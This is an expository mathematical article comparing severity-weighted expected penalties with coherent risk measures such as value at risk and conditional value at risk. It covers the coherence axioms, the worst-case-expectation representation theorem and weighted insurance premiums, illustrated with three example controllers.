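# Severity-weighted expected penalties and coherent risk measures

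## Expected penalties, severity weights and tail risk

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number. Banks and insurers use risk measures to decide how much capital to hold against losses they cannot foresee, and researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning use them to design controllers that avoid rare, very bad outcomes. A designer can also try to avoid such outcomes by minimising the average of a penalty that grows faster than the harm. The two methods look alike because a "coherent" risk measure, meaning one that satisfies four standard axioms, equals the average loss under the least favourable of a set of reweighted probabilities. Whether a steep penalty can replace a coherent risk measure depends on which of the measure's properties the designer needs.

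### From a distribution to one number

A policy is the rule a controller follows. The loss X is the total harm of one run, so higher values are worse. Chance affects every run, so a policy determines only the probability distribution P of X. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of a medical treatment plan. An aggressive plan may have the best outcome for most patients but serious consequences for a minority, while a milder plan does slightly worse for the majority and avoids those consequences. Neither plan is better for everyone, and a designer needs one number for each to choose between them.

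The usual number is the mean, E[X], and as Rigter notes, most algorithms for sequential decisions under uncertainty optimise it. The mean is a reasonable choice for harms that average out over many runs. It is a poor one where a single run can do damage that no number of later good runs will repair. Consider three controllers, each of which does no harm at all in most of its runs:

- A loses 10 with probability 0.10.
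- B loses 100 with probability 0.01.
- C loses 30 with probability 0.05.

Their means are 1, 1 and 1.5. A designer who compares only the means has no reason to prefer A to B, although B's failures are ten times as severe.

### Penalties and severity weights

A penalty function φ, which the designer fixes in advance, is increasing and turns a loss x into a penalty φ(x). The expected penalty of a policy is E[φ(X)], the average penalty under the policy's own probabilities. For losses above zero, φ(x) = w(x)·x, where w(x) is the severity weight. Minimising the expected penalty is the same as minimising the mean loss when the weight is constant. If the weight rises with x, the penalty grows more than proportionally with the loss. The squared penalty φ(x) = x² has the weight w(x) = x, so a loss of 10 is multiplied by 10 and a loss of 100 by 100. The expected squared losses of the three controllers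 are 0.10 × 10² = 10 for A, 0.01 × 100² = 100 for B and 0.05 × 30² = 45 for C.

The weight depends only on the size of the harm. Under the squared penalty, a loss of 30 has a weight of 30 regardless of how often it happens or how it compares with the policy's other losses. Probability affects the expected penalty only through the averaging, and does so proportionally, so halving the chance of a failure halves its contribution.

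Rigter reports that early researchers on risk in Markov decision processes (the standard mathematical model of acting step by step under chance) took this approach, applying a convex function, the exponential, to the cost before averaging it. He is sceptical of the approach, and of the cruder practice of adding large negative rewards for bad events. He argues that reward functions are already hard to design, and that reshaping one to express caution makes it difficult to understand what the algorithm ultimately optimises. This objection concerns the difficulty of choosing φ well, and leaves open whether a well-chosen φ would lead to the same behaviour as a risk measure. Users of risk measures also have to make choices, though often they choose only a single number.

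### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

That single number is usually a tail fraction α, the share of worst outcomes that the designer wants to examine, for example 0.05. Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss at which the worst α share of outcomes begins:

VaR_α(X) = the smallest x for which P(X > x) ≤ α.

Many authors state the level as a confidence, 1 − α, so their VaR at 95% is the VaR at a tail fraction of 5% here. A's VaR at 5% is 10, because it loses more than 0 with probability 0.10, which is above 5%, and never loses more than 10. B's VaR is 0, because it does harm in only 1% of runs. It would still be 0 if each of B's failures caused a loss of a million instead of 100. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, count this insensitivity to severity in the far tail among the most important criticisms of VaR.

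Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst α share of outcomes. For a continuous distribution, it is the average of all losses at or above VaR. The three controllers have discrete loss distributions, so the worst α share can include only part of the probability at a single loss value. The average of all losses at or above VaR may then differ from CVaR. Discrete distributions are the normal case in practice because many models use scenarios and finite samples, as Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) point out in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

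The worst 5% of B's runs consist of the 1% that fail and another 4% that do no harm, so its CVaR is (1 × 100 + 4 × 0)/5 = 20. B's VaR is 0, so averaging all losses at or above VaR would include every run and give 1, while averaging only the losses strictly above VaR would give 100. A fails in 10% of runs, so its worst 5% are all failures and its CVaR is 10. C fails in exactly 5% of runs, and its CVaR is 30.

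Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a formula that handles all these cases. They treat losses as low values of X; with the sign turned round, and v for VaR, the formula is

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) · ( E[X · 1{X > v}] + v · (α − P(X > v)) ),

where 1{X > v} equals 1 in runs with a loss above v and 0 in all others. The first term collects everything worse than the edge of the tail, and the second fills whatever room is left with losses of size v.

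C shows why the care is worthwhile, because any value from 0 to 30 could count as the edge of its 5% tail. The definition of VaR above picks 0, but at a tail fraction of 4.9% it gives 30. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR is the same whichever of the possible edges the formula uses, and that it changes continuously with α. If a tester runs C many times, sorts the losses, and takes the one at the 5% mark as her estimate of VaR, the estimate will keep switching between 0 and 30 however long she tests. Acerbi and Tasche also prove that the average of the worst 5% of her runs converges to CVaR with probability 1.

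The estimate can still converge slowly when failures are rare. In 1,000 runs of B, the tester should expect about ten failures. Each adds 2 to the average of the worst 50 runs, so her estimate has a standard deviation of roughly 6 around the true value of 20. Squaring the losses would not help her. The average squared loss of B is also proportional to the number of failures, so it has the same relative error.

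### The four axioms of coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk ρ should have, and called the measures that have all of them coherent. Their subject was finance, where ρ is the extra capital that would make a position acceptable to a regulator. For losses X and Y the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). A policy that never does more harm than another, whatever happens, should not count as the riskier one.
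- Translation invariance: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for every constant c. Harm that is certain to occur in every run adds its own amount and no more.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(hX) = h·ρ(X) for every h ≥ 0. If every outcome does twice the harm, the risk is twice as large, and so the unit in which one measures harm makes no difference to any comparison.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Limits on the risk from two sources of harm should add up to a limit on the risk from both together.

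Rigter points out that a popular criterion, the mean plus the variance, violates monotonicity, even though that requirement may look too weak for anyone to violate. Suppose a policy always loses 10, so its score is 10. If an engineer removes the loss in half of the runs and leaves the other half unchanged, the mean falls to 5, but the variance rises from 0 to 25 and the score goes up to 30.

Positive homogeneity is the axiom that conflicts most with severity weighting. A designer who squares losses treats a doubled harm as four times as bad, which may be reasonable when the harm is a catastrophe. Expected squared loss also violates translation invariance and subadditivity. For example, adding a loss to an identical copy of itself quadruples the expected squared loss, while subadditivity allows it to double at most. The axioms are conditions on a number in units of harm, and an expected penalty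 is generally not in those units.

VaR satisfies the first three axioms but fails subadditivity. Acerbi and Tasche's counterexample uses two sources of harm. Suppose each causes a loss of 100 with probability 0.03, and the two never occur in the same run. At a tail fraction of 5%, each has a VaR of 0, since each does harm in fewer than 5% of runs. Together they cause a loss of 100 with probability 0.06, so their combined VaR is 100. If the two are independent instead, at least one occurs with probability 0.0591, and the VaR is again 100. A team that tests each component of a controller by VaR may therefore pass every component and still assemble a system that fails the same test. Averaging all losses at or above VaR does not fix this, because it gives 3 for each source and 100 for the pair. CVaR gives 60 for each source and, when the two exclude each other, 100 for the pair, which is within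 the 120 that subadditivity allows.

Emmer and colleagues cite a theorem that VaR is subadditive for elliptical distributions, such as the normal distribution, at any tail fraction below one half. Losses that are zero in nearly every run and enormous in a few do not have an elliptical distribution, so the theorem does not cover them.

That CVaR is always subadditive takes only a few lines to prove, and the argument, again from Acerbi and Tasche, also explains the treatment of lumps. For each outcome let s_X be the share of it that belongs to the tail of X. The share is 1 where X lies above its VaR and 0 where X lies below, and at VaR itself it is whatever fraction brings the average of s_X to exactly α. Then α·CVaR(X) = E[s_X·X]. Now let Z = X + Y, with its own shares s_Z. Subtracting gives

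α·( CVaR(X) + CVaR(Y) − CVaR(Z) ) = E[(s_X − s_Z)·X] + E[(s_Y − s_Z)·Y].

Let v be the VaR of X. Where X exceeds v, s_X is 1, so s_X − s_Z is at least 0; where X is below v, s_X is 0, so s_X − s_Z is at most 0. In both cases (s_X − s_Z)·X is at least (s_X − s_Z)·v, whose average is v·(α − α) = 0. The same holds for Y, so the right-hand side is never negative. Informally, the worst 5% of outcomes for the combined loss are one possible choice of 5% of the outcomes, and no such choice has a higher average X than the 5% that are worst for X.

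### Two rankings of the same controllers

| Controller | Failure | Mean | Expected squared loss | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 with probability 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 100 with probability 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 30 with probability 0.05 | 1.5 | 45 | 0 | 30 |

By expected squared loss the order from best to worst is A, C, B. By CVaR at 5% it is A, B, C. (By VaR, A comes last, behind two controllers with far worse failures.)

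The two methods disagree over B and C because they treat B's largest loss differently. Squaring turns a loss of 100 into 10,000 and a loss of 30 into 900, so B has the larger expected squared penalty even though C fails five times as often. CVaR averages the losses in the tail without reweighting them, and at α = 5% four fifths of B's tail consists of harmless runs. The ranking depends on the tail fraction as well as the method. As α shrinks from 5% to 1%, B's CVaR rises from 20 to 100 while C's stays at 30. The two are equal at α = 1/30, or about 3.3%, and for any smaller tail fraction CVaR ranks the controllers in the same order as the squared penalty.

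### Four meanings of "reproduces"

A designer who wants a penalty to reproduce a risk measure may mean any of four things, and a penalty can achieve one without the others.

The only expected penalty that can agree with a coherent risk measure on every loss is the plain mean. By positive homogeneity, a coherent measure assigns 0 to a loss of 0, and by translation invariance it then assigns c to a sure loss of c. An expected penalty with the same values must therefore have φ(c) = c for every c, which makes it the mean.

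A weaker requirement is that an expected penalty and CVaR rank every pair of policies the same way, even if their values differ. The squared penalty and CVaR at 5% rank B and C differently, but this rules out only the squared penalty. The gentler penalty φ(x) = x^1.2 gives about 1.6 for A, 2.5 for B and 3.0 for C, which is the same order as CVaR. Agreement on these three controllers does not establish agreement on every pair of loss distributions that policies might produce.

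Often, though, the designer has only one problem to solve and needs the measures to agree only on the best policy for it. If policies A, B and C are available, the squared penalty and CVaR at 5% both rank A first, so it doesn't matter that they rank B and C differently. If A is not available, she chooses C under the squared penalty and B under CVaR.

A regulator or safety team may not need the best policy, and may only want to accept policies whose risk is below a limit and reject the rest. A CVaR limit of 15 and an expected squared loss limit of 20 give the same verdict, accepting only A. A CVaR limit of 25 accepts A and B but rejects C. No limit on expected squared loss gives that verdict, because B's expected squared loss is 100 and C's is 45, so any limit high enough to accept B also accepts C.

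## Why a coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation

The average loss of B over its worst 5% of runs is 20. A controller that lost 100 with probability 0.20, twenty times as often as B, would have the same average loss over all its runs. One can compute every coherent risk measure this way, by changing the probabilities of the outcomes and then taking the average loss. The change is always the one that gives the largest average loss among a fixed set of permitted changes, and two coherent measures differ only in that set.

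### Densities and the theorem

Suppose that a run has finitely many possible outcomes, and that outcome i has probability pᵢ > 0 and causes a loss xᵢ. A reweighted distribution Q multiplies each pᵢ by a factor qᵢ, and these factors together form the density of Q. No factor is negative, and the new probabilities pᵢqᵢ add up to 1, which means that E[q] = 1. The average loss under Q is

E_Q[X] = p₁q₁x₁ + … + pₙqₙxₙ = E[qX].

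For B, a density of 20 on the failures and about 0.81 on the harmless runs raises the probability of failure from 0.01 to 0.20.

The representation theorem is as follows. A rule ρ is a coherent risk measure if and only if there is a non-empty, closed and convex set 𝒬 of densities such that, for every loss X,

ρ(X) = max { E[qX] : q in 𝒬 }.

The set 𝒬 is the risk envelope of ρ. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of them. Adding mixtures and limits to a set never raises the highest average loss, because a mixture of two densities gives an average between theirs. The two conditions make the envelope unique. If a density lies outside a closed convex set, some loss has a higher average under that density than under any member of the set, so two different envelopes always give different risks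 for at least one loss. Rockafellar and Royset (2015), in *Superquantile/CVaR Risk Measures*, describe this one-to-one match between measures and envelopes.

Artzner and colleagues proved the theorem for finitely many outcomes. Ang, Sun and Yao point out in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* that a version of this result is much older than the notion of coherence, and they cite a 1981 work by Huber.

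One half of the theorem is easy to check: if ρ(X) is the highest average loss E[qX] over a set of densities q, then ρ is coherent. If X ≤ Y in every outcome, then E[qX] ≤ E[qY] for each q, because no qᵢ is negative, so ρ is monotone. Adding a constant c to the loss adds c·E[q] = c to every average, and multiplying the loss by a positive constant h multiplies every average by h. For subadditivity, the density q that gives the highest average of X + Y satisfies E[qX] ≤ ρ(X) and E[qY] ≤ ρ(Y), so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

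A safety team can therefore build a coherent measure without thinking about axioms. It lists distributions, perhaps one in which sensors fail more often and another in which traffic is heavier, and takes the highest average loss under any of them. Artzner and colleagues call such scenario-based methods universal because, by the other half of the theorem, every coherent measure can be written this way.

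### A proof for finitely many outcomes

Let ρ satisfy the four axioms, and treat a loss as a point X = (x₁, …, xₙ) with one coordinate for each outcome. The graph of ρ is then a surface above n-dimensional space. Consider the region on or above this surface, which consists of all pairs (Y, r) with r ≥ ρ(Y). The region is convex because, for any λ between 0 and 1,

ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ ρ(λX) + ρ((1 − λ)Y) = λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y),

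where the inequality is subadditivity and the equality is positive homogeneity.

Now fix a loss X. The point (X, ρ(X)) lies on the edge of the region. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface passes through this point and has the whole region on one side. The flat surface cannot be vertical, since ρ has a value for every loss and the region therefore extends in all horizontal directions. So the flat surface has a finite slope aᵢ in the direction of each outcome, and it never rises above the graph of ρ:

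ρ(Y) ≥ ρ(X) + Σ aᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) for every loss Y.

The rest of the proof consists of putting well-chosen losses in the place of Y.

Take Y = 0. Positive homogeneity gives ρ(0) = 0, so Σ aᵢxᵢ ≥ ρ(X). Take Y = 2X. Then 2ρ(X) ≥ ρ(X) + Σ aᵢxᵢ, so Σ aᵢxᵢ ≤ ρ(X). The two sides must be equal, and the inequality shortens to

ρ(Y) ≥ Σ aᵢyᵢ for every loss Y, with equality when Y = X.

Next, let Y be a benefit of 1 in outcome i and nothing otherwise, so that yᵢ = −1. This Y is never above 0, so ρ(Y) ≤ ρ(0) = 0 by monotonicity. The inequality also gives ρ(Y) ≥ −aᵢ, so −aᵢ ≤ 0 and therefore aᵢ ≥ 0.

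Finally, let Y be a sure loss of 1. Translation invariance gives ρ(Y) = 1, so Σ aᵢ ≤ 1. If Y is instead a sure benefit of 1, then ρ(Y) = −1, so −1 ≥ −Σ aᵢ, which means Σ aᵢ ≥ 1. The slopes therefore sum to 1.

The aᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they are probabilities and qᵢ = aᵢ/pᵢ is a density. Let 𝒬 be the set of all densities q for which E[qY] ≤ ρ(Y) for every loss Y. This set is closed and convex because linear inequalities define it, and it contains the density found above. Every q in 𝒬 satisfies E[qX] ≤ ρ(X), with equality for that density, so ρ(X) is the maximum of E[qX] over 𝒬. Since X was arbitrary, this completes the proof.

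A risk measure that lacks one of the axioms cannot be written as a worst-case expectation. VaR, for instance, is not subadditive. In the earlier counterexample, two sources of harm each had a VaR of 0, but their joint VaR was 100. If VaR were a worst-case expectation over some set of densities, each source would have an average of at most 0 under every density in the set. The average of their sum would then also be at most 0, so the joint VaR could not be 100.

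Without monotonicity, some weights may be negative. Ang and colleagues study the mean plus λ times the upper semideviation, which is the square root of E[((X − E[X])₊)²], where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. This measure is coherent for λ between 0 and 1, and they give a counterexample for larger λ. Suppose λ = 2 and a policy brings a benefit of 1 in 1% of its runs and has no effect in the others. The policy never does harm, but its score is about +0.01, which is worse than the score of 0 for a policy with no effect. The formula in effect gives the beneficial runs a weight of about −0.99, so the benefit counts against the policy.

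The argument used homogeneity to remove a constant. For a measure that is convex but not homogeneous, the flat surface may miss the origin, and the measure becomes the maximum over q of E[qX] minus a constant that depends on q. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) calls such measures convex risk measures and shows that under homogeneity the constant for each density is either zero or infinite. The envelope then consists of the densities whose constant is zero.

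### Infinitely many outcomes

*Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces* (Delbaen, 2002) extended the theory beyond finite spaces. If losses can take any value in a range, the theorem needs a continuity condition. For bounded losses this is the Fatou property, which means roughly that the risk cannot jump upwards in the limit. Formally, if a bounded sequence of losses X₁, X₂, … converges to X with probability 1, then ρ(X) is at most the lower limit of ρ(X₁), ρ(X₂), ….

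An artificial example shows why the four axioms are not enough. Let u be a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and let ρ(X) be the upper limit of the loss X as u approaches 0. This rule satisfies all four axioms. Let Xₙ be a loss of 1 when u is above 1/n and no loss otherwise. Then ρ(Xₙ) = 0 for every n, but the losses converge to a sure loss of 1, whose risk is 1. A density that matched ρ on every Xₙ would have to assign zero probability to u > 0, which no density can do.

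Even with the Fatou property, the averages may come arbitrarily close to ρ(X) without reaching it. For example, the worst possible loss is a coherent risk measure. It equals 1 for a loss spread evenly between 0 and 1, but every density gives an average below 1. The "max" in the theorem must then be a supremum, the smallest number that no average exceeds. Föllmer and Weber state that every bounded loss has a density that attains the supremum exactly when ρ is also continuous along falling sequences of losses, as CVaR is.

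Gao reports in *A general representation theory for risk measures* that Delbaen's theorem fails on a fairly large class of spaces that contain unbounded losses, but holds there if the measure has additional properties. Ang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that losses have finite variance and adding a closedness condition to the axioms. A tester with a finite sample of runs needs only the finite theorem.

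### The densities behind CVaR

The envelope of CVaR follows quickly from the shares used in the proof that CVaR is subadditive. Suppose one picks a share sᵢ between 0 and 1 of each outcome, with E[s] = α. Of all such choices, the one that takes the worst outcomes gives the largest E[sX], and that value is α·CVaR(X). Dividing by α turns the shares into a density q = s/α, which lies between 0 and 1/α and has an average of 1. So

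CVaR_α(X) = max { E[qX] : E[q] = 1 and 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1/α for every i }.

A density q that exceeds 1/α on a set of outcomes with probability p > 0 cannot belong to the envelope. Consider a loss of 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere. Its average under q is more than p/α, so it exceeds the loss's CVaR, which is the smaller of p/α and 1.

At α = 0.05, no outcome may become more than twenty times as likely as before. Finding the least favourable density under this limit is a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and a simple greedy method solves it. The method multiplies the probability of the worst outcome by 1/α, then does the same for the next worst, and so on until the new probabilities add up to 1. The last outcome to receive any probability may get less than the full factor, and all milder ones get zero. No other allocation does better, because moving probability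 from a milder outcome to a worse one can only raise the average.

For B, the probability of failure rises from 0.01 to 0.20 and the remaining 0.80 goes to harmless runs, so CVaR is 0.20 × 100 = 20. It makes no difference which harmless runs receive the 0.80, so B has many worst-case densities. For C, the probability of failure rises from 0.05 to 1, and CVaR is 30. For A, a factor of 20 would raise the probability of failure from 0.10 to 2, which is impossible. A factor of 10 already makes failure certain, so CVaR is 10.

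Each of these controllers has only one harmful outcome. Suppose instead that a system has two faults, which never occur in the same run. One causes B's loss of 100 with probability 0.01, and the other causes C's loss of 30 with probability 0.05. The worst-case distribution raises the probability of the larger loss to 0.20 and gives the remaining 0.80 to the smaller loss, which is 16 times its original probability. CVaR is then 0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × 30 = 44. The separate CVaRs add up to more, 50, because the worst case for B gives B's fault a probability of 0.20 and the worst case for C gives C's fault a probability of 1, and no single distribution can do both.

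### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Every linear programme has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual has one variable t for the constraint E[q] = 1 and one variable uᵢ ≥ 0 for each limit qᵢ ≤ 1/α:

minimise t + E[u]/α, subject to uᵢ ≥ xᵢ − t and uᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

To see that no permitted density can beat this value, note that xᵢ ≤ t + uᵢ in every outcome. Then

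E[qX] ≤ t·E[q] + E[qu] ≤ t + E[u]/α,

since E[q] is 1 and no qᵢ exceeds 1/α. The smallest uᵢ that the constraints permit is (xᵢ − t)₊, the amount by which the loss exceeds t. Substituting it gives

CVaR_α(X) = min over t of { t + E[(X − t)₊]/α }.

This formula comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. We can show that the two sides are equal without the general duality theorem by setting t to VaR and q to the greedy density. Every outcome with qᵢ > 0 then has a loss of at least t, so xᵢ = t + uᵢ there, and every outcome with uᵢ > 0 has a loss above t, so qᵢ = 1/α there. Both inequalities in the last display therefore become equalities. Ang and colleagues prove the formula in much the same way, with an explicit density that splits the probability at VaR between the tail and the rest.

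The variable t can be thought of as an allowance for harm. The designer accepts a certain charge of t, plus 1/α for each unit of harm above t. Raising t slightly adds that amount to the certain charge and reduces the expected charge for excess harm by P(X > t)/α times that amount. The total therefore falls as long as harm exceeds t with probability greater than α, and it stops falling when t reaches VaR. In the linear programme, t is the dual variable for the constraint that the new probabilities sum to 1. If they could sum to slightly more than 1, the extra probability would go to outcomes at the edge of the tail, where harm equals VaR, so each unit of it would add VaR to the maximum.

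For budgets between zero and the size of the failure, the expression to minimise is simple for all three controllers:

- For A it is t + 0.10 × (10 − t)/0.05 = 20 − t, which falls until t = 10 and reaches 10 there.
- For B it is t + 0.01 × (100 − t)/0.05 = 20 + 0.8t, which is smallest at t = 0 and equals 20 there.
- For C it is t + 0.05 × (30 − t)/0.05 = 30, whatever the value of t.

The flat stretch for C corresponds to the ambiguous edge of its tail. Rockafellar and Royset note that the minimising values of t in general form an interval whose left endpoint is the quantile.

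A poor choice of t can only make the result too high. If the loss is never negative, the expression at t = 0 equals E[X]/α, so a controller's mean loss divided by the tail fraction is always an upper bound on its CVaR. For A this bound is 20, twice the true value. It is exact for B, C and every other controller that does harm in no more than 5% of its runs, so CVaR at 5% ranks these controllers by mean loss alone. For example, a controller that loses 20 in 5% of its runs has the same CVaR as B, which loses 100 in 1%. Among these controllers, CVaR penalizes severity no more than the mean does, although designers often choose it because they fear rare catastrophes.

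For a fixed t, the formula is also an expected penalty plus a constant. The penalty, (x − t)₊/α, is zero up to t and rises in a straight line above it, and is called a hinge penalty. CVaR is therefore both the worst of a set of averages and the lowest value this sum takes over all t. The best t can differ between policies, as it does for A (t = 10) and B (t = 0), and this matters when a designer minimises over policies and t together.

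### A worst case that changes with the loss

The maximum is taken separately for each loss X, and the density that attains it changes with X, so the designer cannot replace P with one fixed, more pessimistic distribution Q and then minimise an ordinary mean. Rockafellar and Royset call the maximising densities the risk identifiers of X. At a tail fraction of 5%, failures become ten times as likely for A and twenty times as likely for C under these densities.

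Fixing Q can even make a bad policy look better than it is. Suppose that B fails when a rare fault occurs, and that another controller guards against the fault by stopping needlessly in every run without it, at a loss of 10. The other controller loses 10 with probability 0.99, so its mean loss is 9.9 and its CVaR at 5% is 10. Under the distribution least favourable to B, the fault has probability 0.20, and the other controller's mean loss falls to 8 because it stops needlessly less often. Evaluating the other controller at its own worst case requires a different distribution, in which the fault has probability zero.

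If Q were fixed, the risk of X + Y would always equal the risk of X plus the risk of Y. Diversification can reduce risk, as in the fall from 50 to 44 in the system with two faults, only because the density can differ from one loss to another.

A designer who uses CVaR may therefore trust the original 1% completely and simply care more about the tail, without believing that B fails in 20% of its runs. Another designer may distrust the 1% and be sure only that no event is more than twenty times as likely as her model implies. If she wants to limit the average loss in the worst case, she will calculate the same number. Rigter treats these as two approaches to planning, in which risk-sensitive methods deal with the randomness that remains when the model is correct and robust methods deal with ignorance about the model. For the evaluation of a single loss, the two give the same result whenever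 the set of plausible models is the risk envelope. Ang and colleagues start from the robust problem of minimising the highest expected cost over a set of distributions and derive risk measures from it.

The robust reading covers only failures that have positive probability under the model. Each distribution in the envelope multiplies the model's probabilities by a density, so a failure with probability zero in the model has probability zero in all of them, and no coherent measure built on that model will reflect it, however small the tail fraction. An engineer who suspects that her simulator leaves out a kind of accident must add it, if only with a tiny probability.

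### Small and large envelopes

The smallest envelope that contains P contains only the density equal to 1 everywhere, so its risk measure is the mean. The largest contains every density, so all the probability can move to the worst outcome, and the measure is the worst possible loss, which is 100 for B. CVaR ranges from the mean to the worst loss, depending on α. At α = 1, no outcome can become more likely, so only P remains. As α shrinks, the limit on how much more likely an outcome can become rises. Once α is no larger than the probability of the worst outcome, CVaR equals the worst loss. For B, this happens at α = 0.01.

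Enlarging an envelope cannot lower the risk of any loss, since the maximum then covers more densities. Many envelopes between the extremes do not belong to CVaR. A designer who worries that CVaR ignores everything outside the tail can average it with the mean in equal parts. The envelope of this average is the same mixture of the two envelopes, so at α = 0.05 the densities lie between 0.5 and 10.5, and no outcome loses more than half of its probability. For the mean plus the upper semideviation, with λ = 1, Ang and colleagues show that the envelope limits the spread of the density q instead of its maximum, by requiring that the root mean square of the difference between q and its smallest value not exceed 1.

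| Measure | Permitted densities | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | only 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 5% | from 0.5 to 10.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 15.75 |
| Mean plus upper semideviation | spread of at most 1 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 7.9 |
| CVaR at 5% | at most 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Worst possible loss | all | 10 | 100 | 30 |

B is worse than C under the mean plus upper semideviation, as it is under expected squared loss. A limit on the spread allows a large factor on a very rare outcome, and in the worst case B's failures become 10.9 times as likely while C's become only 5.2 times as likely. How B compares with C under a coherent risk measure depends on the shape of the measure's envelope.

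Envelopes also help when two teams cannot agree on a measure. If they take the higher of their two numbers for each policy, the result is again coherent, and Ang and colleagues show that its envelope is the smallest convex set containing both of the original ones. If they take the lower number, the result can fail to be subadditive. Suppose one team considers only the average loss on wet days and the other only the average loss on dry days. A fault that costs 1 on every wet day scores 0, because the dry-day average is 0, and a fault that costs 1 on every dry day also scores 0. A system with both faults loses 1 every day and scores 1. If the two envelopes share any densities, the teams can instead keep only those, which gives the highest coherent measure that never exceeds either of theirs. The envelopes in this example share none, since no distribution puts all its probability on wet days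 and all of it on dry days.

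## Weighting by severity and weighting by rank

Every coherent risk measure is an average loss under changed probabilities. An expected penalty keeps the policy's own probabilities and changes the losses. Multiplying a loss by a factor has the same effect on the average as multiplying its probability by that factor, so one can also treat a severity weight as a change of probabilities.

### The reweighting identity

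Let w be a severity weight that is never negative and has a positive average. Dividing it by its average gives q = w(X)/E_P[w(X)], which is never negative and averages 1. It is therefore the density of a reweighted distribution Q, and

E_P[w(X)·X] = E_P[w(X)] · E_Q[X].

The expected penalty is the average weight times the average loss under Q, a distribution weighted towards severe outcomes. For the squared penalty, w(x) = x, so the average weight is the mean loss. Harmless runs have a weight of 0, so all of Q's probability is on failures.

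| Controller | Average weight | Density on failures | Mean under Q | Expected squared loss | CVaR at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| C | 1.5 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 30 |

For A and C, the mean under Q equals CVaR at 5%. For B, the weight makes failures 100 times as likely, while CVaR at 5% makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely.

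The average weight also differs between policies, and this alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose another controller loses 20 with probability 0.20. Its mean under Q and its CVaR are both 20, lower than C's 30 on each measure. But its average weight is 4 and C's is 1.5, so its expected squared loss is 80 and C's is 45. Squaring losses therefore ranks C as better, although C is worse under the reweighted probabilities.

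Without the average weight, the squared penalty would not depend on how often failures happen. B, which loses 100 in 1% of its runs, has the same mean under Q as a controller that loses 100 in half of its runs.

### When the reweighted mean is at most CVaR

Suppose that the density q = w(X)/E[w(X)] never exceeds 1/α. It then belongs to the risk envelope of CVaR, so E_Q[X] ≤ CVaR_α(X). To see when the two are equal, let v be the VaR of X, and let q* be the greedy density that attains CVaR, which is 1/α where X > v and 0 where X < v. Then

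CVaR_α(X) − E_Q[X] = E[(q* − q)·X] = E[(q* − q)·(X − v)].

The last step is valid because q* and q have the same average. Where X > v, q* is 1/α and q is at most 1/α. Where X < v, q* is 0 and q is at least 0. The product is therefore never negative, and its average is zero only if q = 1/α at every loss above v and q = 0 at every loss below it.

A severity weight matches CVaR for a given policy only if it is zero below the policy's VaR and constant above it. If the loss has a continuous distribution, no weight that keeps rising through the tail can match CVaR. The weight w(x) = x matches it for A and C only because each policy's failures are all the same size. The weight w(x) = 1 + x, which also gives harmless runs some weight, has a density of 5.5 on A's failures and 12.4 on C's. Its reweighted means are 5.5 for A and 18.6 for C, well below their CVaRs of 10 and 30.

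If the density exceeds 1/α somewhere, the reweighted mean may be higher or lower than CVaR. For B and w(x) = 1 + x, the density on failures and the reweighted mean are both 50.5, while CVaR is 20. For a controller that loses 10 with probability 0.05 and 200 with probability 0.0001, the same weight makes the loss of 200 about 130 times as likely, but the reweighted mean is only 6.3, while CVaR is 10.4. The reweighted mean is lower because the loss of 200 is still rare after the reweighting, and the loss of 10 has far less probability than it does under CVaR.

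### Weighted premiums

Actuaries have studied the reweighted mean as a way of pricing insurance. An insurer that charges only the mean loss goes bankrupt with probability one in the long run, as Pichler (2013), in *Premiums And Reserves, Adjusted By Distortions*, points out, so the premium has to exceed the mean. Furman and Zitikis (2008), in *Weighted premium calculation principles*, proposed the weighted premium

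H_w(X) = E[X·w(X)] / E[w(X)],

which is the same number as E_Q[X]. Actuaries already had a method that distorts the probability of exceeding each level of loss, and it produces coherent premiums. Furman and Zitikis wanted a class that included premiums which this method cannot produce. Psarrakos (2024), in *Calculating premium principles from the mode of a unimodal weighted distribution*, presents weighted premiums as an alternative to premiums from utility theory, in which an insurer averages a penalty.

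If the weight never falls as the loss rises, the weighted premium is at least the mean. Sendov, Wang and Zitikis (2010), in *Log-supermodularity of weight functions and the loading monotonicity of weighted insurance premiums*, derive this from an inequality of Chebyshev's. To prove the inequality, let X and X′ be the losses of two independent runs of the same policy. The run with the larger loss has at least as large a weight, so (X − X′)·(w(X) − w(X′)) is never negative. Its average, 2·(E[X·w(X)] − E[X]·E[w(X)]), is therefore not negative either, and dividing by E[w(X)] gives the result for the premium.

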